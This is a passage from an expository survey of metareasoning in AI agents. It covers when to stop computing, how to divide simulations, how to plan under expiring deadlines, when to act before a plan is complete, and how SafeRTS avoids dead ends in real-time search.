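| 1 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

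Tolpin and Shimony write in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) that one more simulation in Monte Carlo tree search often cannot change the leading action, whatever its result. This is because the possible values usually have fixed limits.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favors another computation, the best possible policy would also continue. A designer can therefore trust the rule when it favors continuing, but it may stop the agent too early.

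To fix this, they propose the "blinkered" policy. For each option, the agent finds the best plan for examining that option alone, using as many simulations as needed and treating the values of the other options as fixed. It runs the first simulation of the most valuable plan, updates its estimates and compares the plans again, so it can switch to another option after any simulation. In the example, the agent would run the first simulation because it takes the later ones into account.

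This is manageable because the agent can solve the problem separately for each option. In the example, Hay and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 207 simulations for the best policy, so a program can work backwards from there and store the results. In their tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy outperformed every other method they tried. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for computing shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

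The blinkered policy assumes that examining one option reveals nothing about the others, which is false for two swerves that the same trolley might block. It can also miss gains that require examining two options. Suppose A is worth 7 or 13 and B is worth 1 or 9, each with equal probability. Examining only A can't change the choice, because even 7 is better than B's average of 5. Examining only B can't either, because 9 is below A's average of 10. But if the agent examines both, there is a one in four chance that it finds A is worth 7 and B is worth 9. Switching to B then gains 2, so examining both gains 0.5 on average.

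Weitzman's agent could rank its boxes by reservation values that it calculated for each box separately. Hay and colleagues show that no such ranking works in general when the agent can take an option without examining it. In their example, a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer one is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should examine the risky option first. If it is 1, the agent should start with the safer one, because it can fall back on the third option if the safer one turns out to be worth only 0.25.

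### Spending a fixed number of simulations

Sometimes the agent has a fixed budget and gains nothing by finishing early. It then only has to decide how to divide the simulations. Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced, divides the budget equally among several rounds. In each round, the agent simulates every remaining option equally often and then drops the worse half. With 16 options and 64 simulations, there are four rounds of 16 simulations:

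| Round | Options | Simulations of each | Total so far for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Each of the two finalists receives 15 simulations. If the agent had divided the budget equally among all 16 options, each option would have received four.

How much sequential halving helps depends on the options. Suppose 15 options are equally good and one is better by one standard deviation of a single simulation's result. If the agent divides its simulations equally among the options, it picks the best one 59% of the time. Sequential halving raises this to about 69%, if the agent ranks the options in each round by that round's results alone. More than half of the remaining failures happen in the first round, when each option is simulated only once and the best one has a 17% chance of finishing in the lower half.

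That first round is a serious weakness for an agent looking for a rare safe option, because one unlucky simulation can remove the option permanently. The designer may want to start with fewer options or exempt a tested fallback from elimination.

Gumbel MuZero, the planner from the previous section, uses sequential halving to choose its next move. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) explains that sequential halving suits planners that know their search budget in advance. If an agent knows its deadline in seconds instead, it can give each round of halving an equal share of the time.

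An agent that does not know its deadline needs a different version of Sequential Halving. In *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Sagers, Winands and Soemers, 2024), the agent runs the shortest possible set of rounds, then brings back all the options and starts again, keeping the earlier results. With 16 options, each set takes 64 simulations. When time runs out, the agent takes the option with the highest average result.

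Both versions played ten board games against UCT, the usual tree-search rule, with 1,000 to 50,000 simulations per move. The version that knew its budget tended to do best overall, especially with few simulations. In Hex, it won 79% of games against UCT with 1,000 simulations per move but only 55% with 50,000. The anytime version was about as strong as UCT on average, though perhaps slightly weaker with small budgets. Not knowing the deadline therefore weakens play, and the effect seems to be largest when time is short.

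### Why UCT has a different aim

UCT comes from research on slot machines, or "bandits". A gambler with several machines wants to find the one that pays best, but every pull on a worse machine costs money. The gambler therefore wants low cumulative regret, the total lost over all pulls by not having used the best machine each time. At each step, UCT selects the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln n}{n_i}}$$

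where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average result of action $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

A robot that simulates a collision loses only computing time. The final choice is what matters, so the robot should aim for low simple regret, the difference in value between the best option and the one it takes. Tolpin and Shimony cite a proof that, in many cases, the lower a method's cumulative regret (the same difference summed over all its trials), the higher its simple regret.

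With two options that score 0.6 and 0.5 on average, 10,000 simulations and the common setting $c = 2$, the UCT formula assigns about 9,100 simulations to the better option and 900 to the other. An agent that only has to choose an option wastes most of the 9,100, because they confirm a choice that was already clear. The split would be sensible if the agent collected a reward from every simulation, as a gambler does from every play. UCT also has no rule for stopping, because it is based on a problem in which the gambler can keep playing forever.

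Tolpin and Shimony's remedy changes only the first step of each simulated sequence. At that step, the agent might choose the action that currently looks best in half its simulations and spread the rest over the other actions. It still uses UCT for later steps, because there it needs to estimate how good a position is, and a good estimate requires concentrating on the moves a sensible agent would make. In most of their tests, this combination led to better choices than UCT alone.

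Hay and colleagues tested a program that played Go on a small 9×9 board. It chose the first move of each simulation by an estimate of the value of computation, stopped when that value fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn and a tuned threshold, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. Saving simulations helped most at intermediate numbers of simulations per turn. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, a few extra ones on a later turn made little difference.

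The evidence against UCT is mixed. In Sagers and colleagues' tests with simple slot machines, the rule behind UCT sometimes had lower simple regret than sequential halving, although its results varied more. Tuisov describes UCT as an approximation to the value of computation, in that it estimates which action is best in the current position rather than whether the first move will change, and scores an action by how good it might be rather than by the average improvement it would bring.

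Tuisov derives a common rule for route planning in a similar way. A node expansion is one step of a search, in which the planner generates the successors of one state. If the planner already has a complete route, expanding a partial route is useful only if it might lead to a faster one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best partial route to expand is the one with the lowest value of

$$g + wh$$

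where $g$ is the travel time so far, $h$ is the estimated time remaining and $w$ is a weight. With $w = 1$, this is the order used by A*, a standard search method. A partial route with 10 seconds behind it and an estimated 20 to go then comes before one with 24 behind it and 8 to go, by 30 to 32. With $w = 2$, the nearly complete route comes first, by 40 to 50. A larger weight suits a planner whose estimates understate how much the remaining times differ. But the derivation treats each expansion as if it revealed the whole remaining route, when it really reveals only the next step.

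### When the choice of computation is itself hard

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1.

| Site | Value if the metal is there | Chance | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gold | 5 | 1 in 8 | 2 |
| B, silver | 3 | 1 in 2 | 3 |
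| C, copper | 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. If the robot has five units of time, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver and can no longer affect the choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper.

With three sites, a program can compare every possible plan, but the number of plans grows quickly with the number of sites. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the best first test is NP-hard, even if the robot can test each site only once and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1. They show that any method for solving this problem would also solve the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable set of objects into a bag of limited size. The result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, so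 a simple rule may still do well in ordinary ones.

Dividing time among several separate problems is also hard, even when the agent can predict exactly how much each will benefit. In another of their examples, a newspaper can improve its delivery routes in three cities before the trucks leave. With five hours of computing, the best plan spends three on one city and two on another, and saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan spends all six on the third city, and saves 4. An agent that planned for five hours and then received a sixth would already have spent the five on the first two cities, too late to switch to the better plan.

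An efficient method for deciding which option to think about next would exist if each extra hour on a problem brought less benefit than the one before. Many algorithms don't meet this condition because they start with a setup phase that produces no improvement.

### Time spent on metareasoning

Even an approximate rule for choosing what to simulate next takes time to apply. Suppose a robot has 100 milliseconds and each simulation takes 1 millisecond. If choosing each simulation takes 0.01 milliseconds, the robot can run 99. If choosing takes as long as simulating, it can run only 50, and they have to be much better chosen to make up for the smaller number. Sequential halving is attractive partly because it ranks the options only once per round.

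Horvitz and Breese, whose rule for when to stop thinking appeared earlier, also studied how much time to spend on metareasoning. They divide the total time into

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

where $t_e$ is the time for the main computation, $t_m$ is the time for metareasoning that makes it more efficient, and $t_{mm}$ is the time for working out the division between the two.

In one of their models, the quality of the answer is $1 - 1/(r\,t_e)$, where $r$ is the speed at which the main computation improves it. Suppose that $r$ starts at 1 and that each second of metareasoning adds 0.4. Ignoring the small constant $t_{mm}$, the best division is:

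| Cost of delay per second | Metareasoning | Main computation | Net value | Net value without metareasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 s | 6.3 s | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 s | 3.7 s | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.16 | 0 s | 2.5 s | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As the penalty for delay rises, the agent should cut back on metareasoning faster than on the main computation, and at a penalty of 0.16 per second it should do no metareasoning. The gains from metareasoning are modest even when there is plenty of time, although in this case it more than doubles the speed of the main computation when the penalty is lowest.

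Working out how best to divide time between metareasoning and the main computation is a third level of reasoning. An agent could also spend time deciding how long to spend on that, and so on forever. Horvitz and Breese stop this regress with a formula that takes a small, constant time to solve, but the designer must know beforehand how metareasoning affects the main computation.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2015) considers agents without such a formula, in a world that changes while they think. A drone, for example, has to use power to hold its position against gravity or wind while it thinks. Lin treats thinking as one of the agent's actions. At each moment, the agent either runs its planner for one more step, while the world keeps changing, or takes the action that its current plan recommends.

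Lin proves that finding the best policy for this choice is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. However, the method in the proof starts by running the planner to the end and recording every step. By then the agent already has its plan, so deciding whether to plan is pointless. The method also takes longer than planning alone, which brings back the regress.

Lin's practical version uses a planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal. From how these bounds change, the method predicts how much one more step of thinking will improve the plan. The calculation assumes that the agent will never think again after that step, but it is repeated at every step, so the agent can keep thinking. In simulated problems, the method worked best where choosing well when to think could make a large difference.

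### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, must also choose between thinking further and answering. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note that longer reasoning is often unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and can reduce accuracy. They argue that the models have some implicit knowledge of when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. Their method for using this knowledge improved accuracy and efficiency on several sets of mathematics problems.

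*MetaCtrl* (2026) explicitly treats excessive reasoning as a failure of metareasoning. A separate controller monitors the model's work and decides whether it should continue, change direction or stop, so that the model keeps reasoning only while the expected benefit justifies the extra computation. The one-step problem probably matters here too. A single line of a proof rarely changes the answer, so a controller that judged each line by itself could stop a model halfway through a correct proof.

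An agent that can decide when to stop must still decide what to work on. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives this decision to a separate agent, which directs the work and builds on earlier results. On four benchmarks and with three leading models, this approach did better than direct control in every comparison at the main budget settings. It also kept improving with larger budgets, where direct control often levelled off. It used more of its budget than direct control did, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than better choices about what to compute. The extra computation is acceptable when unused budget has no value, but less so when every second of delay makes the outcome worse.

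## When to commit, and when to think again

Some options expire while the agent is still thinking about them. Suppose a robot has two partial plans that each need another five minutes of planning, and both will be useless in six minutes. If the robot divides its time equally, it finishes neither. It should pick one and ignore the other, even if it has no reason to prefer either.

### Plans that expire

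Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019) use this example to introduce a general model in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*. An agent has several partial plans and one processor. For each plan, it knows how likely the planning is to take one minute, two minutes and so on, and how likely the plan is to have expired by any given time. It learns a plan's actual deadline only when it finishes that plan, because the last step may reveal that the plan depends on catching a bus. The aim is to finish at least one plan before it expires.

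If the agent works on plan $i$ for $t$ units of time, starting at time $b$, its chance of producing a usable plan is

$$s_i(t,b) = \sum_{u=1}^{t} m_i(u)\,[1 - D_i(b+u)]$$

where $m_i(u)$ is the probability that the planning takes exactly $u$ units and $D_i(b+u)$ is the probability that the plan has expired by then. One usable plan is enough, so the overall chance of success is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$$

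Suppose a robot has six seconds and three partial plans, and finds out whether each one works only when it finishes planning it.

| Plan | Planning time | Expires after | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 3 s | 50% |
| B | 3 s | 6 s | 60% |
| C | 2 s | 6 s | 40% |

If the robot divides its time equally, each plan gets two seconds, so it finishes only C and succeeds 40% of the time. If it starts with B, the most promising plan, it has time for C afterwards but not for A, and succeeds 76% of the time. If it starts with A and continues with B, it succeeds 80% of the time.

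Shperberg and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, because choosing which plans to finish resembles the knapsack problem. If the agent knows the deadlines, it can take the plans in order of deadline and work on each in a single block. A program can then start with the last plan, calculate the best amount of time to give it for every possible starting time, and work backwards through the others, reusing the results. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, credit this dynamic programming method to a 2021 paper by Shperberg and others. Its running time grows with the number of time steps before the last deadline, so it suits short deadlines and coarse steps, but the problem is still hard when there are many fine steps.

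When deadlines are uncertain, the best policy may also have to adjust its schedule as results come in, though the improvement can be tiny. In one of the 2019 examples, the best fixed schedule succeeds 75% of the time, and switching to a different plan after an early failure raises this to 75.5%.

### Gain now against damage from delay

Even dynamic programming takes too long for a planner that has to choose again after every few steps of its search. The 2021 paper therefore uses a greedy rule, which chooses only what to work on next. For each plan, the rule first finds the highest gain per unit of time if work on it starts at time $b$:

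$$G_i(b) = \max_t \frac{-\ln(1 - s_i(t,b))}{t}$$

The logarithm turns chances of failure, which multiply, into gains that add up. Choosing the best $t$ keeps the rule from neglecting a plan that needs several seconds of work before it has any chance of success. The agent then gives the next slice of time, of length $\tau$, to the plan with the highest value of

$$Q_i = G_i(0) - \gamma\,G_i(\tau)$$

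The second term is the gain still available after a one-slice delay, and $\gamma$ is a weight the designer sets by testing. The score is low for a plan that loses nothing by waiting and high for one that is about to expire.

In the example with three plans, the gains per second are 0.23 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.26 for C. After a delay of one second, A's gain falls to zero and the others stay the same. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the scores are 0.23, 0.15 and 0.13, so the robot starts with A. If A fails, B has no time to spare and comes next. With $\gamma = 0$, the scores would not include the damage from delay, so the robot would start with B and lose the chance to try A.

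The 2019 tests used an earlier version of the rule, which measured urgency by the expected deadline. On average, it found a usable plan in 77% of runs, compared with 52% for always working on the plan most likely to succeed and 36% for dividing time equally among the plans. The rule did best with its separate urgency term switched off, which suggests that the expected deadline was a poor measure of urgency. Elboher and colleagues report that the later version, built into a planner called OPTIC, achieved state-of-the-art results on problems where outside deadlines matter.

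Robots also often do not know how long a plan will take to carry out until they have worked out the exact movements. Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024), in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, give the example of a cook who needs a pot and has to serve a meal in 15 minutes. One pot is nearby but under a stack of dishes, and another is far away but easy to pick up. Suppose a robot spends four minutes planning how to reach the near pot and finds that digging it out will take 12. The 11 minutes left are too few for either pot, because the far one needs two minutes of planning and ten of fetching. The robot would have succeeded if it had started with the far pot.

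Sung and colleagues prove that dividing planning time among such options is also NP-hard. In their tests of navigation and object handling, an approximate method did almost as well as Monte Carlo tree search and needed negligible computing time. The method uses data from earlier planning to predict how long each option will take. Sung and colleagues also explore reinforcement learning for robots without such data, so that they can learn by trial and error how to divide their time.

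### Acting before the plan is complete

If both plans in the opening example needed seven minutes instead of five, no division of the six minutes would help. The agent could succeed only by starting to act before it had a complete plan. Elboher and colleagues extend the model so that the agent can carry out the first actions of a partial plan while it works on the rest, but each action rules out every plan that begins differently.

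In the main example, an agent must reach terminal C at an airport within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes and takes 22, so it arrives after 28. There is an 80% chance that the station adjoins terminal C. Otherwise the agent needs a ten-minute bus ride and arrives after 38 minutes. Working out this last part of the plan takes eight minutes.

The other option is a taxi. Calling it takes two minutes, and the drive to the terminal takes 20. Paying takes either one minute or ten, with equal probability, so the journey takes 23 minutes or 32. The agent needs either four or eight minutes of planning, again with equal probability, to find out which.

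An agent that has to finish its plan first cannot take the train, because it would still be planning when the train left. It can take the taxi only if it starts within seven minutes and payment is quick. It therefore needs the planning to take four minutes and the payment to take one, which gives a success probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

If the agent can act while planning, it should work on the taxi plan for four minutes. With a probability of 0.25, it finishes and finds that payment is quick. It then calls the taxi and arrives in time. Otherwise it boards the train and works out the rest of the route on the way. Its success probability is

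$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.85$$

The same numbers give the results of some simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|
| Divide planning time equally, then act | 0 |
| Finish the taxi plan, then act | 0.25 |
| Call the taxi immediately and plan on the way | 0.50 |
| Take the train and plan on the way | 0.80 |
| Plan the taxi journey for four minutes, then choose | 0.85 |

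Most of the improvement comes from letting the agent board the train without a complete plan. The four minutes of planning beforehand add only 0.05, but they don't delay the agent because the train has not left yet. Elboher and colleagues prove more generally that, when deadlines are known, there is always a best policy that delays each action as long as possible without missing a deadline or making two actions overlap. Waiting keeps other plans available and gives the agent time to think.

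With a deadline of 25 minutes, an agent that had to finish planning before acting would always fail, because it would need to call the taxi within two minutes and planning takes at least four. An agent that called the taxi immediately would succeed half the time.

Elboher and colleagues tested several approximate methods on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. When each move was quick, most methods usually succeeded. As moves took longer and time became tighter, methods that could act while planning did better than those that finished planning first. The most successful methods decided when to act before dividing up the computing time. A simpler method chose what to compute first and acted only when waiting longer would have made that plan too late. It succeeded slightly less often but ran orders of magnitude faster, which matters if the agent has to repeat the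 calculation hundreds of times.

### Why optimism becomes dangerous

Both models assume that the agent has good estimates of how likely each plan is to succeed. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* that a real planner's estimates can be far off, especially early in the search. A bad estimate wastes only a few node expansions if the agent is still just planning, since it can return to the other plans, but acting on that estimate may make those plans impossible.

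An agent can be too optimistic if it assumes that its plans succeed or fail independently. If ten partial plans each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works appears to be 89%. But if all ten depend on the same machine being free, the real chance could be close to 20%. An action that leaves many similar plans open can therefore look much safer than it is.

Coles and colleagues' rule compares the estimated chance of success if the agent takes an action $a$ now, $P_a$, with the estimated chance if it keeps planning for a while, $P_{\text{wait}}$. The agent acts only if

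$$P_a > P_{\text{wait}} + \delta$$

where the margin $\delta$ allows for errors in the estimates. In the tests, it was 0.25, 0.1 or 0.025. The planner must also have made at least ten node expansions among plans that begin with $a$, and have at least ten such partial plans still open.

If an action's estimated advantage exceeds half the margin but the planner has not explored the action enough, the planner can restrict its search to plans that begin with it. Suppose the margin $\delta$ is 0.1 and waiting has an estimated success probability of 0.60. An action with a probability of 0.63 has too small an advantage to change anything. One with 0.75 is good enough to take, but if the planner has examined only three plans that begin with it, the planner will examine more of them first. This is a rough form of the value of computation, because the extra search could show that the action is a mistake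 before the agent takes it.

The main tests came from the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition in which robots move goods around a factory. These used problems with one, two or three robots and simulated processors of different speeds. On slow processors, acting while planning solved many more problems than planning first, but the difference shrank as the processor got faster. Coles and colleagues expect planning first to work better if the processor can finish planning well before the deadline, since acting early then adds risk without any benefit. They suggest acting while planning for space robots, because the processors in those robots are at least ten times slower than those on Earth.

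The precautions mattered on faster processors, where planning first did better if the planner could act after a single node expansion. In the problems with two robots, planning first also did better on these processors if the planner could not restrict its search to a promising action. Actions never failed in any of these tests, so the results probably understate the risk of committing early. Real robots would need to replan when an action took too long or went wrong, and they might also need a larger margin.

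### Thinking during the current action

Recent work on robots applies the same idea to shorter periods. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that keeps reasoning while the robot acts, instead of alternating between the two. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026), robots commit to several actions at once and compute the next batch while these are running. A robot can commit for longer to give itself more time to compute a better next plan.

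The longer an agent commits to a plan, the older the information it acts on. Suppose a robot observes a corridor, plans for 0.8 seconds while carrying out its current actions, and then follows the new plan for another 0.8 seconds. By the end, its information is 1.6 seconds old, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 2.2 m. If the robot halves both periods, the person moves only 1.1 m, but the robot has half as much time to find a good plan. A designer might therefore allow long commitments in an empty corridor and short ones near people.

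### Bold and cautious agents

After committing to a plan, an agent must still decide how often to reconsider it. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested the agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that *Introducing the Tileworld* presented for testing such policies in adjustable environments. Holes appear on the grid, and the agent scores by reaching them before they disappear.

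Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

A simple model shows the same pattern. An agent thinks for $r$ seconds, acts for $a$ seconds and then thinks again. While it acts, its plan becomes useless at an average rate of $\lambda$ times per second, and it wastes the rest of the period. The share of its time that it spends usefully is

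$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda a}}{\lambda (a + r)}$$

With half a second of thinking each time, this gives:

| Plan becomes useless, on average, after | Acts for 1 s | Acts for 5 s | Acts for 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 66% | 89% | 88% |
| 20 s | 65% | 80% | 62% |
| 5 s | 60% | 57% | 24% |

If plans usually outlast the period of acting, the best period is roughly $\sqrt{2r/\lambda}$. An agent in a world that changes four times as fast should therefore reconsider about twice as often. A faster processor also shortens the best period, so reconsidering often can become the better policy even where it wasted too much time on a slower processor. With a processor ten times as fast, for example, thinking takes only 0.05 seconds. In the slowest-changing world in the table, the agent that reconsiders every second then spends 95% of its time usefully, compared with 90% for the one that waits 20 seconds.

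An agent could run a quick check, such as whether its target is still there, and think again only if something relevant has changed, instead of reconsidering at fixed intervals. Some controllers already work this way, recalculating their plan when certain events occur rather than at every step. This saves a lot of computing time, but the agent can miss changes that its designers did not think to check for, such as a new and much closer target.

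### Switching between equal options

An agent that reconsiders often can also keep switching between two options that are almost equally good. For example, the small e-puck robot that tried to rescue two others kept changing direction and often reached neither. An agent can avoid this by keeping its current choice unless another is clearly better.

Suppose a robot is midway between two charging stations, each 20 m away. It moves towards one at 1 m/s and compares the distances again after half a second. The first station is now 19.5 m away and the second 20.5 m. If each distance estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m, there is a 24% chance that the second station looks closer and the robot turns round. If the robot switches only when the other station looks at least 3 m closer, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

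With this margin, the robot sometimes ignores a station that really is up to 3 m closer, which adds up to three seconds to its trip. This short delay is acceptable because the robot nearly always reaches one of the stations without turning back. The margin should not delay a switch when the current option has become impossible or dangerous. If someone steps in front of the robot, it should stop even though it has just decided to go forward.

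But an agent that returns to an option it gave up earlier isn't always being indecisive. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models an agent with a deadline that can either work on its first idea or look for another. The first idea may be fundamentally flawed. An alternative is less risky but takes time to put into practice, so finding one is worth less as the deadline approaches.

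If the agent is confident in its first idea and has plenty of time, the best policy is to try that idea, switch to looking for alternatives if it does not work, and return to the first idea if no alternative turns up in time. For example, a robot might believe it has an 80% chance of being able to free a jammed door, and that if it can, this will take ten minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each further minute of trying. After ten minutes without success, the chance that it can free the door at all has fallen to about 60%, so looking for another route may be better. But if five minutes remain and any new route would take ten, the robot should go back to the door.

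Without a deadline, the agent would not go back to its first idea, because an alternative would stay just as valuable. If effort carried no penalty, the agent would not start with its first idea, because it should look for alternatives while there is still time to use them and fall back on the first idea later.

Carnehl and Schneider apply this to start-ups that rush into their first idea before researching what customers want. Greater confidence in the first idea can reduce a start-up's overall chance of success, because the company puts off looking for alternatives until there is little time to use them. A tighter deadline can make it start looking earlier.

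## Dividing search between reaching the goal and staying safe

An agent that acts before it has a complete plan can end up in a position from which no plan works. A fast-moving robot constantly faces this danger because it may have to choose a new action many times a second, and a single bad choice can trap it. It therefore has to divide each short planning period between searching for a path to the goal and making sure that its next action won't leave it trapped.

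### A fixed amount of search, then a move

Real-time heuristic search is a family of planning methods for agents that must act at regular intervals. The agent makes a fixed number of node expansions, moves towards the best state it has found, and plans its next move while the current one is in progress. Richard Korf set out the approach in 1990, and Sven Koenig and Xiaoxun Sun published a widely used later version, LSS-LRTA*, in 2009. Like A*, LSS-LRTA* expands the state with the lowest $f = g + h$ first, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. When the expansions run out, the agent heads for the state with the lowest $f$ on the frontier, the edge of the area it has searched.

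*Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) compares real-time search with anytime planning, which has no limit on how long the first complete plan may take. That delay is only inconvenient for a vacuum cleaner, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while it plans. In Cserna's simulations, real-time search often reached the goal sooner, while anytime search found shorter routes and did not run into dead ends. Real-time search also cannot guarantee the best route, because it commits to actions before it has a complete solution (*Anytime Heuristic Search*, 2011).

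An agent that searches only its immediate surroundings could go back and forth forever between two states that both look close to the goal. To prevent this, it raises its estimates as it learns more:

$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_{s'}\,[c(s,s') + h(s')]$$

Here $c(s,s')$ is the cost of moving from $s$ to a neighbouring state $s'$. Suppose a robot is in an alcove 2 m from the goal, with a wall in between. The only way out is through a point 1 m away, whose estimated distance to the goal is 3 m, so the alcove's estimate rises from 2 m to 4 m. Each visit can raise the estimates further, until the robot tries another route. *Windowed MAPF with Completeness Guarantees* (2024) builds on the same idea to plan paths for several agents at once.

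LSS-LRTA* always reaches the goal eventually if the number of states is finite, the heuristic is suitable and there are no dead ends. If there are dead ends, the agent may discover a mistake only when it can no longer undo it.

### A wall just beyond the search

In the racetrack problem, a standard test for planners, a vehicle moves on a grid and can change its speed in each direction by at most one cell per step. Suppose it is travelling at 4 cells per step along a corridor, with 30 free cells between it and a wall. The goal is behind the wall, so the vehicle has to turn off before the wall to get there. Its search covers the next three steps.

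The most attractive plan is to accelerate to 5, 6 and then 7. This takes the vehicle 18 cells closer to the goal without hitting anything, so LSS-LRTA* commits to all three steps. But a vehicle moving at speed $v$ needs

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells to stop. At a speed of 7 that is 21 cells, and only 12 are left. The vehicle will crash, although every state it examined was free of obstacles.

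The heuristic makes this more likely because it favours states near the goal, which a vehicle usually reaches by going fast. Searching one step further would not solve the problem in general, since the vehicle could use the extra step to accelerate again.

### Looking for a way out

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeRTS, a method that searches for the goal and for safety separately. The designer supplies a test that marks certain states as safe, meaning the agent can probably still reach the goal from them. On the racetrack, a state is safe if the vehicle is standing still. The designer also supplies a second heuristic, $d_{\text{safe}}$, which estimates how many steps away the nearest safe state is. On the racetrack, this estimate is the larger of the vehicle's horizontal and vertical speeds, because the vehicle can reduce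 its speed in each direction by only one per step.

SafeRTS starts each planning period with a stage budget of ten expansions and repeats the following steps:

1. It expands states towards the goal until it has used the stage budget.
2. It takes the most promising state on the frontier and searches from there for a safe state, using $d_{\text{safe}}$ as a guide and at most the same number of expansions.
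3. If it finds a safe state, it records that every state on the path has a way out and resets the stage budget to ten. If it doesn't, it doubles the stage budget.

Doubling allows for harder proofs without spending too much on a state that may have no way out. With a total of 100 expansions, a planning period might go like this:

| Expansions towards the goal | Expansions for the proof | Result | Total used |
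|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No way out found, budget doubles to 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 8 | Way out found, budget returns to 10 | 48 |
| 10 | 5 | Way out found, budget stays at 10 | 63 |
| 10 | 10 | No way out found, budget doubles to 20 | 83 |
| 17 | – | Planning period ends | 100 |

The agent then picks the best frontier state whose path includes a state with a proven way out, and moves to the last such state on that path. In the corridor, the vehicle would have 19 cells left after the second step and need 15 to stop from a speed of 6. If SafeRTS has proved that the vehicle can stop from there, the vehicle takes the first two steps but not the third.

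If SafeRTS finds no state with a way out, the agent stays where it is when it can. It keeps its search results and adds to them in the next planning period, so waiting gives it more time to search. A vehicle that is already moving cannot stay where it is, so SafeRTS fails if the vehicle also has no proven way out.

In the example, SafeRTS uses 67 of its 100 expansions to search for the goal, while LSS-LRTA* would use all 100. How much lookahead SafeRTS loses depends on how the search branches. If the search spreads evenly over three actions at each step, SafeRTS loses only about a third of a step. If the heuristic keeps the search on a single path, SafeRTS searches only two thirds as far ahead.

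### Racetrack and traffic tests

Cserna and his co-authors tested SafeRTS on three racetracks, with 25 starting positions each, and on 100 random traffic grids. In the traffic problem, which resembles the video game *Frogger*, the agent crosses a 50-by-50 grid while obstacles move across it. There is initially about one obstacle for every two cells, and the agent knows how each will move. About one cell in ten is a bunker, which obstacles cannot enter and where the agent counts as safe.

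They compared SafeRTS with LSS-LRTA* and two simpler safe methods. *Simple safe search* begins each planning period by searching every sequence of actions, up to ten steps ahead, until it finds a safe state. It uses any remaining expansions to search for the goal. The other method, S0, runs LSS-LRTA* as usual and only notes safe states it happens to find.

LSS-LRTA* often crashed when it had little time to plan, and it still crashed in some runs with 1,000 expansions per action. Simple safe search was much safer in both problems, but it wastes expansions on unpromising states. The highest speed it can prove safe is 9, because it has to find a stopping point within ten steps of the present state and a vehicle at a speed of 10 needs ten steps to stop. S0 did better than simple safe search on the racetrack but could not reliably keep the agent safe, because a search that aims only for the goal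 favours high speeds and rarely finds a state in which the vehicle is stationary.

SafeRTS reached the goal in every run. It also had a higher average speed than the two simpler safe methods on the track where Cserna and colleagues measured speed, and in traffic it took only slightly longer than an optimal plan computed in advance. These results are strong, but the tests measured time in node expansions instead of seconds. On a real robot, a fixed number of expansions could run past the deadline in a crowded scene.

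### What the guarantee assumes

Cserna and colleagues prove that SafeRTS keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches the goal, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, and every action has at least some minimum cost.
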